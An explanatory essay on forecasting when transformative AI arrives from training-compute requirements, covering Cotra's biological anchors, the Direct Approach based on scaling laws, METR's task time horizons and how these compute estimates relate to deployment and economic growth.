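# Forecasting the compute needed to train transformative AI, and its effect on deployment and economic growth

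## What is being forecast and how it is measured

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence could change the world economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters who use it assume that AI is limited mainly by computation, the arithmetic a computer performs while training a model. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that can do a wide range of human work, then project when developers will be able to buy that much.

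*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave the method its present form by using estimates of the computing done by human brains and by evolution to guess how much was needed. Cotra wrote the report, which is still a draft, at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Later forecasters have instead used the performance of existing models, or have added a model of the economy in which AI that is not yet transformative already raises output, funds more computing and speeds up research. They define "transformative AI" differently, which explains some of the difference between their dates.

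### Units of computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Amounts in FLOP are total numbers of steps, while FLOP/s measures how many steps a machine performs each second. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten, with 1e24 meaning a one followed by 24 zeros. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

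Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Google's language model PaLM, released in 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. An Nvidia A100 chip delivers about 1e14 FLOP/s and rents for about a dollar an hour, by the figures in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. At that speed, one A100 would need almost 800 years to do PaLM's training and ten thousand would need a month, with a rental bill of about $7 million in either case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4x a year over the last decade. If a run in 2022 used as much compute as PaLM's, its equivalent in 2026 would use roughly 6e26 FLOP at that growth rate, though this is an extrapolation, not a measured run.

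Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Davidson takes 1e15 FLOP/s as a standard median estimate for the human brain. On that estimate, ten A100s, at $10 an hour, could in principle run a model that uses as much compute as the brain. Cotra allows for artificial designs being less efficient than the brain and centres her estimate for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP per second of human-speed thought. A model is trained once, but each copy needs inference compute for every hour it works, which limits how many copies can work at once.

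Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that compute, so it doubles when the compute needed falls by half. The usual example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match its accuracy has since fallen by a factor of about 3 each year.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A run of 1e26 FLOP with algorithms 100 times as efficient as those of 2020 amounts to 1e28 effective FLOP in 2020 terms. Cotra states her requirement for 2020 algorithms, so it stays fixed while the supply of effective compute grows. Measuring supply in plain FLOP and lowering the requirement each year as algorithms improve would give the same date. Comparing a falling requirement with a supply measured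 in effective FLOP would count algorithmic progress twice.

### What "transformative" means

The term "transformative AI" goes back to a 2016 blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, who meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Stanford's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) adds that the transition would happen much faster than those did. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares Karnofsky's definition with several later ones and objects that nobody has made clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. One of the later definitions sets a numerical threshold, requiring AI to replace humans in at least half of all economically useful work. People who speak of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean a far smaller change, as Open Philanthropy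 points out in a note on its own usage.

Cotra defines transformative AI by comparing its effect on economic growth with that of the industrial revolution. She measures growth in gross world product, which Open Philanthropy explains as the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. This growth rose from around 0.1% a year before 1700 to around 1% after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2 to 3% a year, so another tenfold acceleration would bring growth to 20 to 30%. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Cotra counts software as transformative if it could produce such growth when used everywhere that using it would be profitable, even if people don't use it that widely.

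Percentages hide how extreme this is, and doubling times show it better. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% output doubles in about 23 years, at 20% in just under four, and at 30% in about 2.6. After a decade at 3% the world economy is a third larger; after a decade at 30% it is almost fourteen times as large. (For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.)

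A steady growth rate means a steady doubling time, so economic growth accelerates only if the doubling time gets shorter. From a long historical data set, Davidson calculates that the doubling time fell from 223 years in 1820 to 83 in 1870 and 33 in 1913. Since then it has moved between 15 and 31 years, and it was 19 in 2019. Meeting Cotra's threshold would require a doubling time no more than a fifth of the 2019 figure.

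In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky uses a different target, PASTA, which he defines as AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement. Such a system could learn a science from textbooks as well as a person does, then ask questions, run analyses and write papers at the frontier. It would not need to be able to do other kinds of work, such as running a restaurant. Karnofsky focuses on research because he expects everything else to follow from it, but that expectation is not part of the definition.

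The broadest target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks. Cognitive tasks include anything that could be done remotely or that a human brain does on the job, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. "Readily" means that the necessary engineering and workflow changes would pay for themselves and would take an organisation less than a year if it made them a priority. Davidson measures less capable AI by its automation share, a percentage of tasks in which each task is weighted by the wages people earned doing it in 2020.

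None of these targets implies the others. Growth might stay well below 20% even with AGI in Davidson's sense, if construction, machinery or regulation held it back. Genewein and colleagues mention the possibility that AGI turns out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. AI that does half of all paid work could arrive long before AI that does all of it, and might meet the 2019 definition of transformative AI without coming near Cotra's.

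### From a requirement to a date

Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report splits the forecast into how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and when a developer will be able to afford that much. The amount a developer can afford in a given year is the money it will spend on one training run, multiplied by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic efficiency. Each of these three factors has a past trend to extrapolate, but the compute requirement doesn't, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model. Most of the argument over these forecasts is about how to guess that requirement.

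If the largest affordable training run today uses S effective FLOP, transformative AI requires R, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the largest affordable run will reach the requirement in log(R/S) / log(g) years. For example, if S is 1e27 and R is 1e32 (both invented numbers), the gap is five orders of magnitude. It closes in 5 years at 10x a year, which is Genewein and colleagues' rounded estimate of the current rate, and in about 10.5 years at 3x a year.

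In practice, forecasters assign probabilities to a range of compute requirements, so their forecasts also cover a range of dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that 1e29 effective FLOP would be enough, a 50% chance for 1e32 and a 90% chance for 1e36.

| Effective FLOP | Chance that this is enough | Years until affordable at 10x a year | Years until affordable at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
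| 1e29 | 10% | 2 | 4.2 |
| 1e32 | 50% | 5 | 10.5 |
| 1e36 | 90% | 9 | 18.9 |

The probability for a given year is the share of the forecaster's guesses at the requirement that fall below the compute developers can afford by then. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement shifts the date by one year at the faster growth rate and by about two at the slower. This is why forecasters use the method even though their guesses span many orders of magnitude. But if spending or chip production levels off before affordable compute reaches the requirement, the same error may shift the date by decades, and Cotra's own forecast has all three trends slow down or stop eventually.

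The same formula shows how the choice of target affects the date. If AI that can do half of all paid work needed 1e30 effective FLOP and AGI needed 1e32, then at 10x a year the two would become affordable after 3 and 5 years, and at 3x a year after 6.3 and 10.5. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every trend and still publish dates four years apart. The definition matters less within Cotra's own method than one might expect. Epoch AI's summary suggests that she would probably have used the same biological estimates under a somewhat different definition, and Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report notes that her framework can also be used to forecast AGI. She estimates the compute needed to train a model roughly as capable as a human brain. The claim that such a model would then raise growth to 20 or 30% is separate and needs an economic argument.

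This approach assumes that compute is what limits AI developers. Epoch AI gives several reasons to think so. Many of the designs that succeeded in the last decade were decades old and did well only once researchers had the hardware to run them at scale, and performance has improved fairly predictably with compute. Epoch also argued that compute had grown enormously while algorithms had become only 44 times as efficient since 2012, but that reason looks weaker now that compute is estimated to grow about 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x. Compute is easier to measure than ideas, too, because FLOP can be counted. Karnofsky concedes that developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to let the model try important tasks a huge number of times, which might be prohibitively hard for a task like running a year-long research project. He thinks the method is more likely to overestimate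 the compute needed, because someone may find a route that takes much less than brute-force training.

### Four events that share one name

A headline such as "transformative AI by 2040" can mean that by 2040 a developer can afford the training run, a developer has trained the model, people use the model widely, or growth in world output has accelerated.

Cotra's calculation estimates only when the required compute becomes affordable. Hadshar, in a study with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the calculation's output as the probability that this compute is attainable in a given year. Readers often interpret it as the probability that the AI exists. The two probabilities are close only if someone wants to pay for the training run as soon as it is affordable and the run succeeds.

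Using a trained model widely requires enough compute for inference. Suppose that the run of 1e32 effective FLOP in the example used algorithms a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020, so that the hardware performed 1e30 actual FLOP, and that it took 100 days. The same hardware could then run about 12 million copies at human speed, by Cotra's figure of 1e16 FLOP/s for each. That would be a large workforce, but a small fraction of the world's. Davidson therefore separates AI that can perform a task from AI that could fully automate it, which also requires enough hardware to replace everyone now doing the task. Law and habit can slow adoption further, but his date for full automation is when AI could take over the tasks, so it excludes those delays.

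Economic output may lag behind even wide use of AI. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour with no new machines, buildings or technology raises world output only about fourfold, because no amount of thinking can replace physical inputs such as the materials of a house. He therefore treats output as a lagging indicator and warns that dangerous capabilities could appear well before any economic sign of them. The economist Anton Korinek observes in *Comments on GWP Growth* that gross domestic product is defined from a human point of view, and that the activity of AI systems could take off while such measures stagnate.

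The events need not happen in this order. Karnofsky points out that systems well short of PASTA could earn enough, or help researchers enough, to bring the final training run forward. Weaker AI would then be in wide use before the final training run became affordable. And because Cotra's definition depends only on what the software would do if people used it wherever it was profitable, a forecast of her date could be correct even if the world economy grew by 3% that year.

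## Estimating the compute needed from brains and evolution

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra starts from the human brain, which already does the full range of human work, and asks how much computation it took to produce one. Counting from birth to age 32 gives about 1e24 FLOP, and counting from the first animals with neurons gives about 1e41. She uses six such reference points, which she calls biological anchors, and gives each a probability of being roughly right. Most of the probability goes to anchors between these two figures that estimate the compute needed to train an artificial neural network somewhat larger than the brain.

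Forecasters had used the brain to predict when AGI would arrive before Cotra did. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s in about 2000. All three based their forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs each second, which helps estimate the compute needed to run a mind that already exists. Cotra's main change was to estimate the compute needed to train one.

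### How much the brain computes

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so a figure for it in FLOP/s is a guess at how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. Cotra's central estimate is 1e15 FLOP/s. Karnofsky traces the analysis behind it to Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each one passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. That makes 1e13 to 2e15 signals a second. If a computer needs about one FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, Cotra's estimate lies near the top of the resulting range. If it needs a hundred, the range becomes 1e15 to 2e17 FLOP/s. Biologists can count synapses, but it is much harder to determine how many FLOP each signal requires.

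The same conversion gives roughly 1e12 FLOP/s for a mouse, which has about 1e12 synapses. By that measure, the largest models of 2020 were bigger than a bee's brain and a little smaller than a mouse's, so comparing their abilities with those of the two animals is a crude check on the approach. Karnofsky cites a comparison by Guille Costa, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, which concluded that AI systems could probably match the most impressive things honeybees do. Cotra finds nothing obviously wrong with the idea that the models of 2020 were somewhat more capable than bees and well short of mice. This check can't detect an error of a factor of ten or even a hundred, because there is no common scale for the abilities of bees and language models.

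Cotra estimates that a transformative model would need 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, with about three orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that processes 4,000 words a second goes through about a thousand subjective seconds in each real one. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, had briefly compared technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the artificial devices tend to use between ten and a thousand times as much energy, which puts Cotra's tenfold allowance at the low end of his range.

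### One lifetime, or all of evolution

A person takes about 32 years, or 1e9 seconds, to grow from infancy to peak productivity. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 FLOP in that time, only about ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doesn't think so little compute could train a transformative model, so for the lifetime anchor she multiplies the 1e24 FLOP by 1,000, a factor she admits is somewhat arbitrary.

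Her main reason is that machine learning needs far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about a hundred 32-year lifetimes to read. AlphaStar played StarCraft for the equivalent of about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful evolved expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Finally, a lifetime of learning is more like making a mind than running one, and in Christiano's comparison, artificial things did three to five orders of magnitude worse on the cost of making them than on the energy they used.

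The result is a median of 1e27 FLOP. If so little compute were enough, there would be a good chance that a company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Plenty of companies could afford that, but none had done it. Cotra therefore lowers the probability of small requirements under every anchor. She rules out anything below 1e23 FLOP and applies a discount that shrinks to zero between 1e23 and 1e27. This removes about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and raises its median to 1e28. It removes about 10% under the short-horizon anchor, described below, and hardly affects the others. She gives the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%.

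At the other extreme, she assumes that researchers would have to perform as much computation as evolution did. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. She estimates the computation happening at any one time from nematodes, tiny worms of which about 1e21 are alive at once. At 1e4 FLOP/s each, they perform 1e25 FLOP/s in total. By the same method, the seven billion people alive when she wrote perform about 7e24 FLOP/s, and there were no people for almost all of this history, so she treats the average ancestor as something like a worm. Multiplying 1e16 seconds by 1e25 FLOP/s gives 1e41 FLOP.

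Researchers could surely improve on natural selection. They could use much smaller populations and test directly for the behaviour they wanted, whereas survival in the wild is a noisy measure of intelligence. Cotra doesn't lower her median for this, because she may also have left things out, such as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of early animals with hardly any neurons. She describes treating the two as cancelling out as a fudge, and says she spent the least time on the evolution anchor, which she gives a weight of 10%.

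### Training a network the size of a brain

For the anchors that matter most in her forecast, Cotra doesn't count any biological process from start to finish. She takes the size of the model from the brain and the cost of training from machine learning. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the number of subjective seconds in one training example, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), and K × P^α is the number of examples. Her central values for the constants are K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of examples by about 1.7.

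The number of parameters, P, can be estimated from F. In common network designs, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP in every forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into one output. To keep up with people, a model would need between 0.1 and 10 passes a second, given that English speakers say about 2.5 words a second in conversation and human reaction times are around a quarter of a second. These ranges imply between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra divides F by about 30 and gets 3e14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

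H, which she calls the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. When a model is learning to predict the next word, each word shows whether the prediction was right, so the horizon is about a second. If it is learning to run a company well, the evidence might take years to arrive, and the model has to run for all that time to produce a single example. She divides the possible horizons into three ranges, each a thousand times as long as the one before: short (1 second to 17 minutes), medium (17 minutes to about 12 days) and long (12 days to 32 years). Within each range she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

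The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. With 3e14 parameters, P^0.8 is 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 examples, about two per parameter. At 8.8 hours each, these examples would add up to 2e19 subjective seconds of experience, or about 650 billion years. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, training would take 2e35 FLOP.

Cotra's stated median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3e34, about seven times lower, probably because she uses a wide distribution for every term in the formula, and the median of the result needn't equal the product of the central values. Her medians for short and long horizons are 1e31 and 1e38, while Epoch AI gives 1e32 and 1e37. Since only the horizon changes, the medians for successive horizons should be three orders of magnitude apart, so both pairs look like different roundings of about 3e31 and 3e37.

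### Which horizon matters

The horizon, H, is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty, and Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found it the most contentious part of the analysis. The compute requirement is proportional to H, and reasonable guesses for H range from a second to several years.

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a model that could do most jobs, or advance an unfamiliar science, would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all the parameters a little after each batch of examples and needs vastly more data than people do. The method had been in use for decades, and researchers seemed unlikely to fix this inefficiency by hand, so she expects them to train models to be good learners, which she calls meta-learning. Evolution presumably did the same with animals,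 selecting the better learners over lifetimes of months or years. If it takes as long to find out which of two models learns better, each training example also lasts months or years.

This would also explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. Suppose learning an unfamiliar video game takes an hour of play and a brain a tenth the size of a mouse's. With 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second, the formula gives about 2e25 FLOP, which Cotra prices at $200 million. Nobody would have paid that much for a program that could only learn video games. The facts also fit a simpler explanation, that researchers had not yet found a good way to do meta-learning.

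Training could avoid long examples in several ways. Human judges can immediately reward a model for steps they expect to help later, as parents reward children for doing homework. Much long work consists of short steps of reasoning, so a model that has learned the steps may only have to string them together. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and produces an essay by doing so repeatedly. Some long-term behaviour may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. Cotra points to OpenAI Five, a program that beat strong human players at Dota 2. She says a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI trained the program with a horizon of only about two minutes, and its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

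A real training run would mix horizons, and the average is very sensitive to the mixture. If 1% of examples last a year and the rest are negligibly short, the effective horizon is almost four days. Cotra also tries giving a fixed fraction of the data to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. The average falls from 4.4 years to 15 minutes as that fraction rises from 20% to 80%. The evidence available in 2020 could not settle which average was closer to the truth. Cotra initially leaned towards thinking that long examples would dominate, but ended the project unsure.

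Several researchers told Cotra it was plausible that learning to predict what comes next would account for most of the training compute, which would make the horizon short. Karnofsky thinks her treatment of this question definitely errs towards overestimating the compute needed. One reader who replied to her post releasing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines*, called the report the best thing anyone had written on the subject but argued that her estimate of the compute requirement was substantially too high. He didn't think this counted against the method, because anyone who disagrees with the estimate can put in a different distribution and keep the rest.

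### The genome

The genome anchor allows long horizons without requiring as many examples. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. For this anchor, Cotra uses the same formula with 7.5e8 parameters instead of 3e14 and a horizon of between one and 32 years. The median is 3e33 FLOP, which is below the medium-horizon figure even though each example lasts for years.

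Taken literally, this would require a network that performs more than ten million FLOP per parameter each second, whereas Cotra assumes about 30 for ordinary networks. Researchers would have to work out how a genome builds a brain or invent something equally compact, and she doubts they could do either quickly. She finds the idea more plausible as a guess at how many long examples an ordinary network would need, with the rest of its training using less compute.

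She also argues that the genome anchor, which she gives a weight of 10%, makes meta-learning suspiciously cheap. A mouse's genome is as long as a person's, so learning to learn video games should take 7.5e8 hour-long examples and cost under $3 million, and somebody should have managed it by 2020. But this assumes one example per parameter. Her own formula requires about 28 for a model with so few parameters, which raises the cost to almost $80 million. That is not far from the $200 million she considers too expensive for anyone to have tried, so the failure of early meta-learning is much weaker evidence against the genome anchor than she suggests.

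### From six anchors to one distribution

Cotra set the weights by starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down. She is 90% confident that a training run at or below the scale of evolution would succeed with 2020 algorithms, given suitable data and environments. For a run at or below the long-horizon anchor, she says 80%, though she can see how someone might say a third. She gives the three lowest-compute anchors a combined 35%. The medium-horizon anchor gets 30% because she thinks the shortcuts above could plausibly shorten a horizon of months or years by a factor of a few hundred, but probably not several hundred thousand.

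| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% | 90% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% | 100% |

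(Epoch AI's summary has the weights for short and long horizons the other way round.)

The last row gives a 10% probability that every anchor is too low. Cotra thinks 25% would be defensible but can't see how anyone would defend 50%. Ancestral animals together performed more computation in one second than AlphaStar did in its entire training run. If machine learning were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. When she calculates dates, Cotra treats the 10% as meaning no transformative AI this century.

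Each anchor has its own probability distribution, spread over many orders of magnitude, and the combined forecast is their weighted sum. The probability that x FLOP would be enough is

P(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + w₆F₆(x)

where wᵢ is the weight of anchor i and Fᵢ(x) is the probability, if that anchor is right, that x is enough. Suppose for simplicity that each anchor put all its probability on its median. The running total would then pass 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, at 3e34 FLOP. The real distributions overlap, which smooths the steps into a curve.

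The weights are judgements, and changing them shifts the overall median a lot. If someone agreed with every individual median but put 50% on short horizons, 10% on medium and 5% on long, the simplified total would pass 50% at 1e31 instead. That difference of 3.5 orders of magnitude corresponds to three and a half years if effective compute grows 10x a year, or about seven years if it grows 3x.

### Whether the anchors tell us anything

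Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. As a comparison, he says that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews his dispute with Cotra.

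This objection is strongest against the conversion factors. Cotra assumes that a model needs ten times the brain's FLOP/s, and that training needs a thousand times a lifetime's FLOP. Both factors rest on loose comparisons with other technologies, since nobody has measured either ratio for intelligence. Basing the model's size on the brain's can also move the estimate in the wrong direction. If researchers discovered that smaller networks trained on more data could match larger ones with less total compute, transformative AI would require less compute than before. But the formula would still use 3e14 parameters, with more data for each, so its estimate would rise.

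Defenders of the biological anchors reply that the estimates can be useful without being accurate. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still values the method. Epoch AI explains how training one enormous model, an unusually brute-force way to build AI, can serve as a soft upper bound. If this would work at a given cost, developers would choose a different method only if it were cheaper. On this view, Yudkowsky's point that machines may use computation quite differently from brains mainly suggests that the requirement is smaller. Cotra calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, and Karnofsky considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning already improves much faster than natural selection did.

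This kind of upper bound holds only if brute force would succeed. Some critics think that no amount of trial and error will produce human reasoning without a fundamentally new approach. Karnofsky replies that, for this objection to hold, the missing ideas would have to be too hard for researchers to find in several decades, even with money and talent pouring into the field. Cotra acknowledges that training might get stuck on mediocre solutions no matter how large the network is. The bound from evolution is also less secure than it appears, because anyone able to ask how much computation it took to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that is extremely rare. If Earth was lucky, repeating evolution's 1e41 FLOP of computation might usually fail to produce intelligence.

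Even if the bound holds, it doesn't show how far below it the true requirement lies. The only firm lower limit in Cotra's distribution comes from the observation that no company had trained a transformative model by 2020, which is evidence about markets rather than biology. The anchors can therefore support a claim that some very large amount of compute would probably be enough, but they give much less reason to centre a forecast on 3e34 rather than 1e30. Karnofsky suspects that the estimate is too high, but he keeps his best guesses close to Cotra's because he prefers to err on the conservative side.

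## Estimating the compute needed from how current models perform

The biological anchors are based almost entirely on things other than how well AI models perform. Researchers have since measured two performance trends that a forecaster can extrapolate instead. Language models predict text better when developers train them with more compute, and newer AI systems complete longer tasks than older ones. To estimate the training compute needed from either trend, the forecaster still has to guess what level of performance would be transformative, and most of the uncertainty comes from that guess.

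### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, ask how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert judge can't tell from a person's. Their method, known as the Direct Approach, starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average, over all tokens in the text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and is measured in nats. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of E, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, and their sum is the excess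 loss.

Excess loss determines how hard it is to tell the model's text from human text. Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person would be to write each token, and how likely the model would be. She starts with even odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities after every token. If a person wrote the text, each token adds the excess loss, on average, to the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote it. The number of tokens she needs is therefore roughly

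tokens = ln(odds) / excess loss

If the excess loss is 0.001 nats per token and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, she needs ln(100) / 0.001, or about 4,600 tokens. That is a little shorter than the average scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens. Liu observes in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that halving the excess loss doubles the time the judge needs.

Real judges don't know these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a human expert learns from each token at a fixed fraction of the ideal rate. Nobody had measured this slowdown factor, so Epoch AI polled its staff. Their answers had a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The staff also guessed how long a text a model would have to write, while still fooling the judge, to count as transformative. They started from the length of a scientific paper, because a model that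 could produce genuine research would probably transform the economy. Their 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

The scaling law converts these lengths into compute. Cutting the excess loss to a tenth of its value takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, assuming Epoch AI's central values for the constants and the best split of compute between parameters and data.

| Excess loss (nats per token) | Tokens an ideal judge needs for odds of 100 to 1 | Tokens a judge 53 times slower needs | Training compute (FLOP, 2023 algorithms) |
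|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 2,400 | 1e26 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 24,000 | 3e32 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 240,000 | 1e39 |

The range of text lengths from the poll therefore covers about 13 orders of magnitude of compute, even if the slowdown factor is exactly 53. Raising that factor from 10 to 290 lowers the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution is hardly narrower than Cotra's, which they criticize for spanning over 20 orders of magnitude. They argue more convincingly that experiments could narrow theirs. In one they propose, volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and accuracy. Until someone runs such experiments, the forecast depends heavily on the poll. Convergence Analysis, a research group, found that reasonable changes to the untested inputs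 moved the median date a few decades later.

### Whether imitation implies competence

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound because imitating experts perfectly is harder than matching their abilities. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from a human player only after 250 moves. Most games are over by then, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no person would use. Epoch AI allows for this by moving each estimate of the requirement closer to 1e25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run in 2023. It keeps five-sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so 1e39 becomes 1e35. (With trends in spending, hardware and algorithms added, the median date was 2029.)

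The argument is sound for an ideal judge, who would eventually detect any mistake that experts make less often than the model, but it is weaker for a human judge. A long proof with one subtle error could pass as an expert's work and still be worthless. A model might also write a convincing report of an experiment without being able to run it or predict the result. The slowdown factor of 53 lowers the compute requirement by about 11 orders of magnitude, and this reduction is justified only if the differences that human judges miss don't matter for the work.

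Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the approach elegant but thinks human judges are not only slow but also make errors, taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other. He points out that a model could write almost perfectly most of the time and occasionally make a revealing mistake, as image generators did with badly drawn hands. He also wonders whether texts that contain new discoveries fit the statistical assumptions behind the calculation. He thinks most of the uncertainty is about whether the scaling law will continue to hold. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it from models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP, mostly on internet text, and the last row of the table extrapolates it by 15 orders of magnitude and applies it to scientific writing.

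The bound may also be far too high. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, rewarding them for solutions that a computer can check. This has produced large gains in coding and mathematics that a scaling law for predicting text doesn't account for.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do by the length of the tasks they complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given probability. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert two hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean the model can work unattended for that long.

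Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR makes the measurement. The version METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, and a program scores each attempt. METR pays engineers to try each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. Each AI model attempts the tasks repeatedly, and METR then fits a curve to the results:

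ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human time, and a and b are constants for the model. The 50% horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero. At the 80% horizon, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so the right-hand side equals ln 4, or about 1.39. This happens at a shorter length.

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. These figures imply that b is about 0.95, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by 0.39. On the same curve, the model would succeed on 28% of tasks lasting 110 minutes and 98% of tasks lasting about three minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about the three-minute figure than the 55-minute one.

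METR's 50% horizons rise from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, METR gives "at least 16 hours", and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so the set includes few that such a model might fail. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% they would expect if attempts were independent.

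Estimates of the horizon's growth rate depend on the period measured. METR first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3x a year. In January 2026 it calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17x a year, though it later corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to about a fifth. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, or 8x a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about 10x a year. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and can't keep doing so once that share is large.

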